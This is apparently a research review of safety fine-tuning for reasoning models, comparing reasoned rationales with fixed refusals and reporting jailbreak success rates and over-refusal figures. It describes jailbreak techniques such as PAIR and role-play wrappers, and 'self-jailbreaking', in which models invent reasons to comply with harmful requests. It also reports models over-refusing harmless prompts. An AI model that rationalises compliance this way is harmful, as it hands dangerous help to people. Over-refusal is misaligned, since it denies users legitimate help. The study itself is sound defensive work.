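The default rationales came from a capable reasoning model and had passed a safety filter. To find out why they protected models so poorly, the researchers had OpenAI's o3 check them for five faults. The faults it found included failing to recognise that the request was harmful, hesitating over whether to fulfil it, refusing but giving away useful details such as the components of a poison, and reaching the right conclusion but then giving an answer that contradicted it.

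The researchers call the remaining fault weak vacillation. The rationale firmly rejects the harmful core of the request but then considers how far to go along with the harmless material around it, such as a persona, a story or an output format. In one example, a user asks how to hire a hitman without getting caught and wants two replies, one from "GPT" and one from an unscrupulous character called "Hackerman". The rationale rules out giving real instructions, then works through how to keep both characters convincing without saying anything dangerous.

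A safety filter has little reason to reject an answer whose rationale shows weak vacillation, since the answer contains nothing harmful. The share of default rationales with weak vacillation rose from 33 per cent before filtering to 66 per cent after it, while most of the other faults became much rarer. Because filtering only removes examples, the share could double only if ReasoningShield rejected at least half of DeepSeek-R1's default answers.

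The researchers tested the effect by training the 7B model on three sets of 250 default examples. The first set had passed only the usual filter. The second also excluded every fault except weak vacillation, but the attack success rate did not fall. The third excluded weak vacillation as well, and the rate fell from 45 to 21 per cent.

Their explanation is that such examples teach a model to comply partly with harmful prompts. Jailbreaks like PAIR rely heavily on framing, and a model that has learned to enter the role-play is already closer to giving the harmful answer. A teacher as capable as DeepSeek-R1 can play the character and still withhold the dangerous part, but a 7B student may learn to play the character better than it learns to withhold. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes a similar failure,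 in which training on responses from OpenAI's o1-mini made the student models less safe. The paper suggests that small flaws in the teacher, which jailbreaks got past 3.1 per cent of the time, grew into notable failures in the students.

The evidence for weak vacillation is good but not conclusive. It comes from one model and small training sets, and the fault-free rationales may differ from the others in length or in the jailbreak templates they respond to. Rewriting only the vacillating passages and keeping everything else the same would have been a cleaner test. Training on the fault-free set still gave an attack success rate of 21 per cent, three times the rate with 1,000 improved rationales, so either the number of examples or something else in the improved instructions must account for the remaining difference.

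Those instructions rule out partial compliance by telling DeepSeek-R1 not to consider other ways of fulfilling the request. Averaged over the four models, PAIR succeeded 63 per cent of the time against models trained on default rationales and 13 per cent against those trained on improved ones. The instructions did not remove the fault entirely. In the paper's sample of an improved rationale, the user asks how to make ricin, a poison, and wants the reply to begin with a villain's laugh. The rationale sets out a reply that opens with the laugh and then refuses. The criteria the researchers gave o3 count this as weak vacillation, because the reply meets the user's demand about wording even though it refuses.

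The Tsinghua researchers treat partial help with a harmful request as a fault, but OpenAI's safe-completion training rewards something close to it. A detective story with no working instructions would score well on both safety and helpfulness under the reward that Yuan and colleagues used. Partial help may be safe to teach through reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did, but risky to teach by having a model imitate another model's text, as the Tsinghua study did. The Tsinghua study also did not measure whether users lose anything when a model refuses the harmless part of a request.

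### Why the fixed refusals did little

The results for the fixed refusals have an odd feature when broken down by attack. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent before and after training.

| Model | Plain requests | PAP | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 60 → 62 | 64 → 64 | 66 → 64 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 46 → 32 | 52 → 22 | 82 → 50 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 36 → 26 | 56 → 16 | 64 → 38 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 → 0 | 84 → 2 | 92 → 2 |

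Plain harmful requests should be the easiest to refuse, and Wang and colleagues' refusal-trained models answered between 1.5 and 11 per cent of them. Here, the 8B and 32B models answered more plain requests than persuasively disguised ones, and the training had no visible effect on the 7B model.

The training data offer a likely explanation. Every harmful prompt contained a jailbreak template, and every harmless prompt was a plain question from XSTest. A model can therefore predict the fixed refusal perfectly by detecting the template, without assessing harm. At test time, a plain harmful question looks like the harmless examples, and a long persuasive prompt looks more like the harmful ones. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) reports a related shortcut in safety-trained reasoning models, which learned to link formatting templates with safe responses and became less safe when the templates were missing.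 Formatting templates differ from jailbreak templates, but training sets built from either carry the same risk.

Rationales seem to protect against this shortcut, since they have to discuss the request itself. Models trained on short rationales answered at most 10 per cent of the plain requests. But a developer could also easily weaken the shortcut by adding some plain harmful requests to the refusal-only set. The study therefore tests refusal-only training under unfavourable conditions.

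No model was trained on PAP or PAIR, so both count as unseen attacks here. But the models' training included 20 jailbreak templates with role-play and instruction wrappers, and PAIR often generates similar ones. The low rates for good rationales therefore show transfer between related jailbreaks, which is easier than the transfer from plain requests to jailbreaks that Wang and colleagues tested.

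The harmless examples may also have weakened the fixed refusals. Their answers average 1,428 tokens, so the 100 of them add about 143,000 supervised tokens to every training set, while 1,000 fixed refusals add 17,000. Refusals make up 11 per cent of the supervised tokens in the refusal-only set. Text about harmful prompts makes up 52 per cent in the set with short rationales and 80 per cent in the set with default ones. If the training software averaged the loss over tokens, about nine-tenths of the refusal-only models' training went towards answering harmless questions at length.

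This mixture also taught the models to close the thinking section immediately and refuse if a prompt is harmful, and to think at length before answering if it isn't. This choice comes at the very start of the reply. The researchers observed that a model trained this way leaves the thinking section empty when it identifies a prompt as harmful, but may reason as usual before giving an unsafe answer. In one failure they show, the model accepts a request for a fictional guide to manipulating someone into suicide and plans the guide step by step. The refusal-only models could therefore think at test time, but their training had not taught them to think about harm.

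Using a single sentence for all 1,000 refusals also removes variety. The results in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* suggest that part of the gap may come from the lack of variety rather than the lack of reasoning. Varied refusals of about the same length would separate the two effects.

### The exception of Qwen3-14B

On Qwen3-14B, the fixed refusal was the safest training target. The model trained on it gave harmful answers to 2 of the 150 attacks (1.3 per cent) and refused 4 per cent of the harmless questions, a lower share than with any rationale that substantially reduced attack success. Templated rationales were the next safest target. With them, the model gave harmful answers to 2.7 per cent of the attacks but refused 14.7 per cent of the harmless questions.

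After this training, the model's score on LiveCodeBench, a set of 166 competitive programming problems, fell from 63.9 to 25.9 per cent, or about 63 fewer problems solved. Its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition stayed at 80.8 per cent, and its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, fell by less than two points. R1-Qwen-32B got worse at mathematics instead after the same training. Its MATH-500 score fell from 92.2 to 52.2 per cent and its AIME score from 71.7 to 52.5 per cent, while its coding score rose slightly. None of the rationales caused losses this large, and the two smaller models lost little with any training target.

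The researchers conclude that some minimum of reasoning is essential for safe decisions. In their Qwen3-14B results, though, ability fell but safety did not. A likely cause is that the models sometimes left the thinking section empty on ordinary problems too, as Twist and colleagues found with chemistry fine-tuning. Counting how often each model skipped its thinking on the benchmarks would show whether this happened, and might also explain why one model lost coding ability and the other lost mathematical ability.

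Qwen3's design may explain its safety result. Users can switch the model's thinking on or off, and when it is off, the standard prompt format inserts an empty thinking section. The fixed refusal has the same format, so the training may have pushed Qwen3-14B towards a mode it already had. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that models with both modes are less safe with thinking enabled. If so, the 1,000 refusals mainly switched off Qwen3-14B's thinking and taught it little about harm. Running the untrained model on the same attacks with its thinking off would test this with very little compute.

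The result also doesn't hold across the Qwen3 family. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) trained smaller Qwen3 models on DirectRefusal, the dataset of direct refusals from *Safety Tax*. The 4B model's harmful answers on HarmBench fell only from 38.2 to 33.1 per cent, while its refusals on XSTest rose from 0.8 to 32 per cent. The 0.6B model's refusals on XSTest rose from 5.2 to 83.6 per cent. The two studies used different training data and tests, so model size may not explain the difference.

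### Changing the teacher

The researchers ran their further experiments only on R1-Qwen-7B. One of them replaced the model that wrote the rationales.

| Rationale | Teacher | Attack success rate (%) | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | DeepSeek-R1 | 38.0 | 2.7 |
| Default | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.0 | 8.0 |
| Improved | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Improved | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.7 | 13.3 |
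| Short | GPT-4o | 7.3 | 12.0 |
| Short | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.7 | 8.0 |

Changing the teacher moved the attack success rate by 7 to 8 points each time, but not always in the same direction. Gemini's default rationales led to a lower rate than DeepSeek-R1's, but its improved rationales led to a higher rate and twice as much over-refusal. Improved and short rationales still beat default ones with either teacher, and they tied at 14.7 per cent with the replacement teachers. However, no teacher wrote both long and short rationales.

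### Number of examples, learning rate and harmless data

The researchers also trained with 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 safety examples. Using 1,000 examples instead of 100 substantially lowered the attack success rate for every kind of rationale they tested, while over-refusal rose slightly and reasoning scores stayed stable. They recommend about 1,000 as sufficient.

The small end of this range allows a rough token match, since 100 templated rationales have about 17,600 supervised tokens, almost the same as 1,000 fixed refusals. At equal rows, the figures for this model were 4.0 per cent with templated rationales and 63.3 per cent with refusals. The advantage of rationales must be smaller at equal tokens, because 100 rationales protected the model much less than 1,000 did. The smaller set also covers a tenth as many prompts and gives far fewer weight updates per pass, so the loss of protection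 can't be attributed to tokens alone.

The learning-rate experiment tested four values from 1 × 10⁻⁶ to 1 × 10⁻⁴. The best was 5 × 10⁻⁶, where three kinds of rationale reached their lowest or nearly their lowest attack success rate. A lower rate left the models much more vulnerable, and higher rates damaged both safety and reasoning. The fixed refusals do not appear to have been included in this experiment. Training the 7B model on them did not change its attack success rate, which could be a sign of undertraining. Their best learning rate could be quite different because they are such short, repetitive targets.

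Removing the 100 harmless examples, which made up 9 per cent of the rows, lowered the attack success rate for rationale-trained models from between 4.0 and 7.3 per cent to between 1.3 and 2.0 per cent. It also raised over-refusal to as much as 54.7 per cent, enough to make a model unusable. The mix of harmless data therefore matters in any comparison between training methods, because it can change over-refusal more than the choice between two kinds of rationale does.

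The over-refusal rates are probably too low, because the harmless training questions and the 150 test questions both come from XSTest and have the same style, although no question is in both groups. This bias may be large in the study's comparison with earlier safety-trained models. The 7B model trained on 1,000 improved rationales refused 6.7 per cent of the test questions and had an attack success rate of 6.7 per cent. RealSafe-R1-7B, trained on 15,000 examples, refused 36 per cent and had an attack success rate of 3.3 per cent. A model trained on 1,000 examples in *STAR-1* refused 34 per cent and had an attack success rate of 18.7 per cent. The improved rationales may be better at teaching models to separate harmful from harmless requests, but part of their lead in over-refusal could come from the 100 harmless training questions. A test that put harmless requests into the same jailbreak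 templates would be more informative, because it would show whether the models had learned to recognise harm or only to refuse role-play.

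## From fifty examples to forty thousand

If the amount of training text explained the advantage of rationales, recipes with more data should produce safer models. Published recipes range from 50 safety examples to 40,000, and *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) reports results for both extremes on the same tests. The largest dataset gives the least protection. All the recipes compared use rationales, so the results test whether volume alone predicts safety, but not how bare refusals would have performed.

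### Three datasets on the same tests

Yong and Bach study a side effect of teaching models to reason. After training on harmless mathematics, science or coding problems, models that used to refuse harmful requests begin to find reasons to answer them. When asked for a strategy to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, one model reasons that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, although the request doesn't mention this.

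To repair this, they added 50 random examples from STAR-1 to 1,000 science and mathematics examples with reasoning, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the mixture. The model's attack success rate on StrongREJECT was 4.9 per cent, compared with 80.2 per cent when it was trained without the 50 examples, and its scores on mathematics and science tests held up. The table gives the results for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, beside those for other safety-reasoning datasets. WildJailbreak is a collection of jailbreaks that use thousands of different tactics.

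| Safety data | Examples | StrongREJECT, attack success (%) | WildJailbreak, attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 81.7 | 94.1 |
| Sample of STAR-1 | 50 | 8.1 | 24.6 |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 7.8 | 21.4 |
| SafeChain | 40,000 | 22.3 | 47.0 |

StrongREJECT has 313 prompts, so the results of training on 50 and 1,000 examples differ by about one prompt on that test. If the rationales were equally long, SafeChain would have 800 times as many supervised tokens as the 50-example sample. The model trained on SafeChain still gave harmful answers nearly three times as often on StrongREJECT and nearly twice as often on WildJailbreak as the model trained on 50 examples.

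The two datasets were built in very different ways. The *STAR-1* researchers collected about 530,000 harmful instructions from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, which left 41,000. They gave DeepSeek-R1 the relevant safety policy for each instruction, and it wrote reasoning and an answer. GPT-4o then scored every example from 0 to 10 on safety, on use of the right policy and on the logic of the reasoning. 2,368 examples scored 10 on all three, and the researchers chose 1,000 of these, keeping a balance of sources and types of harm.

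According to *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (Hu, Datla and colleagues, 2026), SafeChain's developers sampled 50,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, had a 70-billion-parameter R1 model answer each one five times, and dropped every prompt for which Llama-Guard judged any of the five answers unsafe. This filter removes the prompts that the R1 model had the most trouble answering safely. SafeChain's result on WildJailbreak is also more surprising because its training prompts come from the same collection as the test.

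The training procedure varies within the shared table. Yong and Bach mixed their 50 examples into the reasoning data, whereas the STAR-1 project trains on its examples after a model has learned to reason. The choice of judge matters too. In *STAR-1*, an 8B Llama model trained on the dataset gave unsafe answers to none of the StrongREJECT prompts and 7.2 per cent of the WildJailbreak prompts, far below the 7.8 and 21.4 per cent in the table. That paper used Llama-Guard as its judge, while Yong and Bach used GPT-5 with a strict threshold that counts a reply as harmful if it contains even one useful detail.

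Fifty examples could be enough because the models had little left to learn. Before their reasoning training, the models that Yong and Bach tested gave harmful answers to fewer than 5 per cent of the StrongREJECT prompts. Afterwards, they could still label 95 to 99 per cent of those prompts as unsafe when asked. The 50 examples therefore only had to restore their earlier tendency to refuse. About 37 per cent of the repaired Qwen model's safe replies still contained a self-jailbreaking passage in the reasoning, so the examples had mainly made the model less likely to comply. Fifty bare refusals might have achieved some of that, but Yong and Bach did not train a model on them.

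### One dataset at two sizes

A cleaner test of volume changes only the number of examples. The *STAR-1* researchers trained two DeepSeek-R1-Distill models on a random 1,000 SafeChain examples and on all 40,000. They also trained on two versions of their own dataset, one made from examples with lower GPT-4o scores and one from examples with higher scores. The table shows the safety rate, which is the percentage of responses that the judge labelled safe, averaged over four benchmarks.

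| Training data | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8 | 45.4 |
| SafeChain, random 1,000 | 66.1 | 67.1 |
| SafeChain, all 40,000 | 71.3 | 70.6 |
| STAR-1, lower-scoring 1,000 | 76.0 | 83.9 |
| STAR-1, higher-scoring 1,000 | 90.3 | 93.3 |

Training on a random 1,000 of SafeChain's 40,000 examples produced about 85 per cent of the improvement from training on all of them. The other 39,000 added 5.2 points for the smaller model and 3.5 for the larger one. On StrongREJECT alone, both models did slightly worse with the full set. Choosing higher-scoring STAR-1 examples over lower-scoring ones, with the same teacher and number of examples, added 14.3 points for the smaller model and 9.4 for the larger one.

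*When Models Outthink Their Safety* compares SafeChain and STAR-1 on Qwen3 models, where SafeChain did not improve safety. Averaged over five safety tests, the attack success rate of the 8B model was 41.7 per cent before training, 42.3 per cent after SafeChain and 16.2 per cent after STAR-1. The 14B and 32B models showed the same pattern. Training on SafeChain may pull a model towards the behaviour of the teacher model that generated the data, which would help a very unsafe model but not one already about as safe as the teacher.

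Part of STAR-1's lead may come from over-refusal, because all 1,000 of its prompts are harmful. In *STAR-1*, two models trained on it answered an average of only 68.9 per cent of the safe XSTest prompts. Adding harmless prompts that resembled the harmful ones raised this to 78.1 per cent but lowered the safety rate from 94.0 to 90.3 per cent.

### Seven hundred examples chosen from forty thousand

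Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, used models' internal states to choose training examples. They first trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal state at one token and estimates the probability that the model will refuse. They then ran it over the reasoning of several models. In poorly aligned models, the estimated probability of refusal rose during the reasoning and levelled off, then fell sharply over the last few tokens before the answer. They call this drop the refusal cliff. Like Yong and Bach's results, it suggests that the models detect harm but then fail to refuse.

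For each training prompt they computed a misalignment score:

MS = I − I′

Here I is the refusal probability on the plateau and I′ is its value at the end of the reasoning. A prompt with a plateau of 0.9 and a final value of 0.2 scores 0.7. They ranked 40,000 examples from WildJailbreak's training set by this score and kept the top 700. For comparison, they trained on the full set and on two larger selections, one chosen by keyword rules and one by LlamaGuard. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for two R1-Distill models on JailbreakBench's plain harmful requests and WildJailbreak's jailbreaks.

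| Selection | Examples | JailbreakBench, 8B | JailbreakBench, 7B | WildJailbreak, 8B | WildJailbreak, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 0 | 32.0 | 31.2 | 19.0 | 38.0 |
| Largest refusal cliff | 700 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| LlamaGuard | 5,616 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 1.8 |
| Keyword rules | 21,566 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| Full set | 40,000 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The 700 examples produced more than 90 per cent of the full set's improvement on JailbreakBench and between 76 and 86 per cent of it on WildJailbreak. With one pass through the data and a batch size of 4, training on them took 175 weight updates, compared with 10,000 for the full set. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by about one point with the 700 examples and by two or more with the full set. But the full set still gave better protection. On WildJailbreak, the 7B model gave six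 times as many harmful answers after training on the 700 examples as after training on the full set.

The study didn't include a model trained on 700 random examples, so it can't show how much the selection contributed. The SafeChain result suggests that a random sample would have done well too. Yin and colleagues also don't state whether the training targets contained reasoning, so their result is evidence about the volume of safety training data in general, not about rationales in particular.

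### More supervised tokens, less safety

In the comparisons so far, extra examples brought small gains or none. In one experiment in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, extra supervised tokens did harm. In Safety Backtrack, one of the paper's methods, the model first reasons about a harmful request in its usual way, including any passage where it persuades itself to help. It then writes a self-check that revisits the faulty steps, followed by a safe answer. All three parts go into the training example, but the loss normally covers only the self-check and the answer.

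To test this choice, they also trained a model on the same prompts and training texts with the loss on the entire sequence, so only the supervised tokens differed. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, and the untrained model is Qwen3-8B.

| Test | Untrained | Loss on self-check and answer | Loss on everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry-Bench (harmful requests) | 45.5 | 16.1 | 23.6 |
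| StrongREJECT | 13.6 | 1.5 | 5.4 |
| WildJailbreak | 38.8 | 8.0 | 22.4 |
| PAIR | 81.7 | 26.8 | 59.8 |

Supervising the whole sequence made the model less safe on every test than masking the loss on its flawed reasoning, and more than doubled the success rate of PAIR. The extra supervised tokens were that flawed reasoning, so training on them taught the model to reproduce the steps that had led it to comply. With those tokens masked, the model still reads the steps but learns only how to recover from them. Even without the mask, training made the model safer than before, presumably because every example still ended in a correction and a safe answer.

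The experiment shows that more supervised text about harm doesn't always help, but extra tokens of sound reasoning still might. This fits the Tsinghua study's finding on weak vacillation, where rationales that entertained part of a harmful request protected models poorly.

### Equal rows, unequal tokens

Several studies train models with and without rationales on the same number of examples. Hu and colleagues built the dataset for one such comparison from 16,000 general instructions and 4,000 harmful requests with refusals. For each example, they gave GPT-4o the question and the existing answer and asked it to write the reasoning that connects them. The rationale explains why the request is harmful or safe and, if it is safe, works towards the answer.

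They fine-tuned four pre-trained models in four ways, each time on 20,000 rows. The table shows the attack success rate in per cent, averaged over plain harmful requests and 20 ways of disguising them, such as slang, persuasion, ciphers and other languages.

| Model | General rows only, no rationales | General and safety rows, no rationales | General rows only, with rationales | General and safety rows, with rationales |
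|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 39.7 | 26.0 | 28.5 | 7.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.0 | 11.3 | 24.0 | 7.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.6 | 9.2 | 16.4 | 5.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 41.0 | 30.2 | 25.2 | 6.6 |

Rationales lowered the rate for every model. With safety rows included, it fell by about 18 points for Llama-2 and 24 for Mistral, but by less than 4 for the two Llama 3 models, which plain refusals had already made fairly safe. On persuasive requests, the Llama 3 models did about a point worse with rationales. General knowledge scores changed little, except for Mistral's, which rose by seven points.

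The fourth column shows that rationales on harmless questions alone, with no refusals in the data, cut attack success by 8 to 17 points. For Mistral, they reduced it more than the 4,000 refusals did. Some of the benefit credited to safety rationales could therefore come from general practice in reasoning. But the harmless rationales also state why each question is safe, so these models practised a safety check on every training example. A third arm combining bare refusals with reasoned harmless answers would help to separate these effects, but this study, like Wang and colleagues', lacks one.

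The refusals also make the comparison less clear. In the sample that Hu and colleagues showed GPT-4o, a man who wants to cheat on his wife gets a refusal, an explanation of the harm and some advice. If that is typical, their models without rationales still learned reasons, though shorter ones that appeared in the visible answer, so they were not strictly refusal-only by this report's definitions.

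Nguyen and colleagues trained three models on the same 20,000 rows and also measured over-refusal. They added a third method, odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), a form of preference tuning that uses no reasoning. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

| Model | Training | WildJailbreak, attack success | StrongREJECT, attack success | XSTest, harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
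| Llama-3.1-8B | Plain | 47.8 | 34.3 | 59.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | With rationales | 45.3 | 6.7 | 42.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Preference | 21.8 | 1.2 | 34.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Plain | 44.2 | 31.0 | 36.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | With rationales | 38.6 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Preference | 3.4 | 0.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Plain | 35.3 | 7.4 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | With rationales | 36.6 | 4.3 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Preference | 18.8 | 3.8 | 32.0 |

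Rationales helped a great deal against the fixed templates that Nguyen and colleagues applied to StrongREJECT, at least for Llama and Gemma. On WildJailbreak's 2,000 more varied attacks, the gain was 5.6 points for Gemma and close to zero for the other two models. The most consistent effect of rationales was to reduce over-refusal, by 17 to 38 points. But the researchers counted refusals on XSTest by searching for set phrases, and a model that reasons first may word its refusals differently, so the true reduction could be smaller.

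Preference training had the lowest attack success rates throughout, which shows that written reasoning is not the only way to improve on plain fine-tuning. Its dataset had a different number of rows from the other two methods, because ORPO needs a good and a bad response to each prompt and the researchers could assemble these for 11,179 prompts. Preference training also seems to have reduced general ability somewhat. On 200 general knowledge questions, the Llama model scored 28.5 per cent after preference training, 31.5 after training with rationales and 35.5 after plain training.

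*STAR-1* contains the most closely matched of these comparisons. The researchers deleted the thinking section from all 1,000 examples and left the prompts, answers and training settings unchanged. The table gives average safety rates in per cent, where higher is safer.

| Model | Before training | STAR-1 with reasoning | STAR-1 without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 35.8 | 90.3 | 54.1 |
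| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 45.4 | 93.3 | 79.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 55.7 | 94.6 | 89.5 |
| Qwen-1.5B-Instruct | 81.6 | 94.1 | 94.9 |
| Qwen-7B-Instruct | 80.7 | 93.8 | 97.5 |
| Llama-8B-Instruct | 85.0 | 91.4 | 97.7 |

Removing the rationales reduced safety in the three reasoning models, most of all in the smallest, but increased it in the three ordinary chat models. On WildJailbreak, the Llama chat model gave safe responses 99.6 per cent of the time without reasoning and 87.2 per cent with it. The researchers suggest that the unfamiliar reasoning style disrupts the safety habits a chat model already has. But the dataset contains only harmful prompts, so a chat model could also have reached 99.6 per cent by refusing nearly everything.

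Matching rows doesn't control for the extra tokens, teacher text and thinking. The chat model results show that these don't guarantee an advantage, but where rationales do perform better, any of the three could be the cause.

### What volume explains

Within one recipe, adding examples helps most when the dataset is small. In the Tsinghua study, which tested 100 to 2,000 examples, gains levelled off at around 1,000, much as they did for SafeChain, and Wang and colleagues' larger dataset did not reliably help their refusal-trained models. This early levelling-off fits the latent-knowledge argument, though models with no earlier safety training may need more examples.

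The number of training examples is a poor predictor of safety across different recipes. Raising the quality threshold for STAR-1's examples improved safety two to three times as much as using forty times as many SafeChain examples. Recipes differ in their prompts, teacher instructions, filters and starting models, and each of these can matter more than the number of examples.

These results count against the idea that a model becomes safer in proportion to the amount of text it trains on. Like the Tsinghua results, they are still consistent with a threshold effect, because 50 rationales could already supply the necessary minimum of varied text about harm. Testing for a threshold would require a refusal-only set with as many supervised tokens and as much variety in wording as the rationales.

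## Rationales written by a stronger model and by the model itself

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote most of the rationales in the studies so far, and both are much stronger than the models trained on their text. A rationale contains far more of its writer's judgement about a request than a stock refusal does, so the student may be learning a stronger model's judgements as much as a habit of reasoning. In the Tsinghua study, changing the teacher alone shifted the attack success rate. A researcher can control for the teacher by having one model write both sets of targets, or by having the student write its own.

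### New rationales against old answers

*Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) describes AIDSAFE, a method in which copies of the open model Mixtral 8x22B write safety rationales together. One copy lists the user's likely intentions, good and bad. Another drafts reasoning and an answer under five written safety policies, and further copies correct the draft for up to three rounds. A last copy removes repetition and doubtful steps, which shortens the reasoning from about 900 tokens to about 600. The researchers used this method on 5,000 harmful prompts from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, and prepared reasoned answers to 5,000 ordinary prompts in a similar way.

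The baseline's targets were the safe answers that already came with the two datasets, without any reasoning. The comparison is row-matched, but the two conditions differ in who wrote each target and in the final answer the user sees, as well as in the reasoning. The targets for ordinary prompts differ too, because Mixtral also wrote reasoning for those after being shown the correct answers. The baseline is also not strictly refusal-only, since a safe answer isn't always a refusal.

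The table shows percentage results for two student models, Mistral-7B (which had little safety training) and Qwen2.5-7B (which had a lot). Higher is better in every row.

| Test | Mistral, untrained | Mistral, old answers | Mistral, AIDSAFE | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, old answers | Qwen, AIDSAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, safe responses | 76.0 | 79.6 | 96.0 | 94.1 | 88.0 | 97.0 |
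| WildChat (real users' unsafe prompts), safe responses | 31.0 | 33.5 | 86.0 | 95.5 | 59.4 | 96.5 |
| StrongREJECT with jailbreaks, safe responses | 51.1 | 67.0 | 94.0 | 72.8 | 59.5 | 95.4 |
| XSTest, harmless prompts answered | 98.8 | 87.6 | 91.8 | 99.2 | 98.0 | 93.6 |
| General knowledge, correct answers | 35.4 | 31.4 | 34.5 | 75.8 | 55.7 | 60.5 |

Training on the old answers lowered Qwen's rate of safe responses on WildChat by 36 points and its general knowledge score by 20. Kumarage and colleagues suggest that extra safety training can override the safety a model already has. The old answers may also have been worse than the ones Qwen would have written itself. If so, part of the gap between the two training sets comes from the difference between old and new text, not from reasoning.

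AIDSAFE does include one comparison with a fixed teacher, in which models were trained on reasoning that Mixtral wrote in a single pass, without the rounds of correction. These models were about as safe as the AIDSAFE models but refused many more harmless prompts. Most of the safety gain therefore came from having Mixtral's reasoning at all, and the rounds of correction mainly reduced over-refusal. An arm without reasoning would have been very easy to add by keeping the AIDSAFE answers and deleting the text before them, as STAR-1 did with its own data.

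### Models that write their own safety data

Lee and colleagues' method, ThinkSafe, uses no teacher model. A frozen copy of the model being trained writes the training responses. In a step they call refusal steering, they put a short instruction before each harmful prompt, stating that the prompt is harmful and that the model should refuse, and the copy writes its reasoning and a refusal. The copy answers harmless prompts with no instruction. Llama-Guard-3 filters out responses it classifies as unsafe, and the model then trains on the rest without the instruction.

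When told that a prompt was harmful, Qwen3-4B wrote a response that passed the filter for more than 99 per cent of the harmful training prompts. Training on those responses cut its rate of harmful answers from 38.2 to 9.6 per cent on HarmBench and from 43.0 to 7.5 per cent on WildJailbreak. Its refusal rate on the harmless XSTest prompts rose from 0.8 to 2.8 per cent, and its average on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 74.5 to 77.2 per cent.

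The steering is essential. As a control, Lee and colleagues left out the instruction and applied SafeChain's filter, which keeps a prompt only if all five sampled answers are safe. If the model answers a prompt safely with probability α, the filter keeps that prompt with probability α⁵, which is 3 per cent when α is 0.5 and 77 per cent when α is 0.95. The filter therefore keeps mostly prompts that the model already answers safely and from which it has little to learn. They measured safety as the mean of the harmful-answer rates on three tests and the refusal rate on XSTest, so lower is better. Qwen3-8B scored 19.6 before training, 21.3 after training on the control data, and 4.5 after training with ThinkSafe.

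A model that writes its own training data still gets outside help. It is given labels showing which prompts are harmful, so it never has to recognize a disguised harmful prompt while writing its rationale. Llama-Guard-3 then selects the training examples and also scores the harmful-answer tests. Filtering with a different classifier, WildGuard, gave almost the same results, so the model is unlikely to have learned one filter's quirks.

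The method also needs a model that already knows something about safety. The filter removed 13 per cent of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B's steered refusals, and after training the model still answered 74 per cent of StrongREJECT prompts harmfully, down from 82 per cent. Lee and colleagues expect that a base model with no safety training might not produce any usable refusals. Their results support Wang and colleagues' latent-knowledge argument for models that have had some safety training, but the base models in Wang and colleagues' main experiment had had none.

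### Removing the reasoning from refusals only

ThinkSafe allows a cleaner test of the reasoning itself because one model writes all the responses. Lee and colleagues deleted the reasoning from the refusals but kept it in the answers to harmless prompts. The prompts, the filter, the number of examples, the visible answers and the model that wrote them all stayed the same. The studies by Wang and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues did not include this arm, which combines bare refusals of harmful requests with reasoned answers to harmless ones.

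| Model | Safety average, untrained | With reasoning in refusals | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-7B | 43.7 | 29.5 | 44.4 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 39.1 | 19.1 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 48.2 | 29.6 | 27.0 |

Removing the reasoning from the refusals eliminated the safety gain for the 7B model and left about a quarter of it for the 8B model. For these models, practice in reasoning on harmless prompts therefore did not replace rationales about harm. The smallest Qwen model scored slightly better without the reasoning. The safety average combines harmful answers with over-refusal, so some of the larger models' loss could come from extra refusals of harmless prompts.

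The effect on ability was sometimes larger than the effect on safety. When the reasoning was deleted from the refusals used to train Qwen3-4B, its reasoning average fell from 77.2 per cent to 57.8 per cent and it gave more harmful answers. The deleted passages were about crime and violence, so deleting them can hardly have removed any mathematics. Lee and colleagues suspect the mixed format is the cause. The model has to learn to think before harmless answers but not before refusals, which may disrupt its reasoning in general. Twist and colleagues saw a similar drop after fine-tuning on chemistry answers without reasoning. The mixed format could have hurt safety too, in which case the experiment overstates how much the content of the rationales contributes. The control suggested earlier, which uses the model's rationales for other harmful prompts as filler, would avoid the mixed format.

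### Familiar and foreign text

Fine-tuning on another model's text changes more than safety. The student also has to learn the other model's vocabulary, its order of argument and its way of opening a paragraph. Lee and colleagues express the cost with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. Let p be the original model's distribution over answers to a prompt, α the probability that one of its answers passes the safety filter, and p⁺ the distribution of its passing answers. For any set of passing targets r,

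KL(r ‖ p) = −log α + KL(r ‖ p⁺)

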